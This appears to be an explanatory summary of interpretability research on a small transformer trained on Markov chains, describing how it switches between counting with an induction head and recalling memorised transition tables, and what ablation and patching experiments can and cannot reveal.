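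Recalling a table takes much less context than estimating one. Picking one of 64 chains takes 6 bits of information, but estimating a new table means estimating 90 independent probabilities. With 128 chains, an ideal learner that recalls tables nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, while one that counts needs about 10,000 to do as well. If a model keeps its accuracy when most of the context is missing, it may therefore be using the context to select something it memorised.

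Gibson and colleagues traced how the transformer implements each solution. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured the change in the predictions. To count, the model uses an induction head that averages over all earlier matches instead of copying one. To recall a table, it uses what they call a task recognition head. The first attention layer brings together neighbouring states, and the first feedforward layer encodes each pair. The second attention layer averages the pairs over the whole sequence, and the last feedforward layer predicts from that average and the current state.

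The first feedforward layer is essential for recall. Suppose the model placed the vectors for the previous and current state side by side and averaged these pairs over the sequence. Long sequences like ABABAB and AABBAABB would then give the same average, because A and B each appear half the time in both positions. A feedforward layer can give each pair its own code, so that the average shows how common AA, AB, BA and BB are.

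To check what the average represents, the researchers took the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted according to the first chain's table. Removing the output could have shown that the model needed it, but not that the output identifies a chain.

The solution the model learned depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, it went on to memorise them. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned to count and later switched to memorising. Above that, it should keep counting however long it trains. An ablation can therefore reveal an induction head that the model stops using later in training.

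Near the lower threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains with different seeds. Some developed an induction head fairly early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. They attribute this to a race between induction and memorisation, in which the mechanism that gets ahead receives more of the training signal. When they slowed the learning of the induction mechanism without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold.

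Forcing the second attention layer to attend equally to every position should affect the two kinds of model differently. It would stop an induction head from selecting matches, but should do little harm to a task recognition head, which already attends almost equally to every position.

Gibson and colleagues also trained new models with equal attention in that layer from the start. These models could still learn to predict new chains, as long as their vectors had about 100 numbers, as many as a transition table has entries. They read the transition probabilities from the average that equal attention produces, without using an induction head. Retraining can therefore succeed even if the original model relied entirely on induction.

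A result from one ablated model may thus depend on its training data, its random seed and when its training stopped. Running a few more seeds may not reveal this. If half of all runs develop an induction head, three runs will either all develop one or all lack one a quarter of the time.
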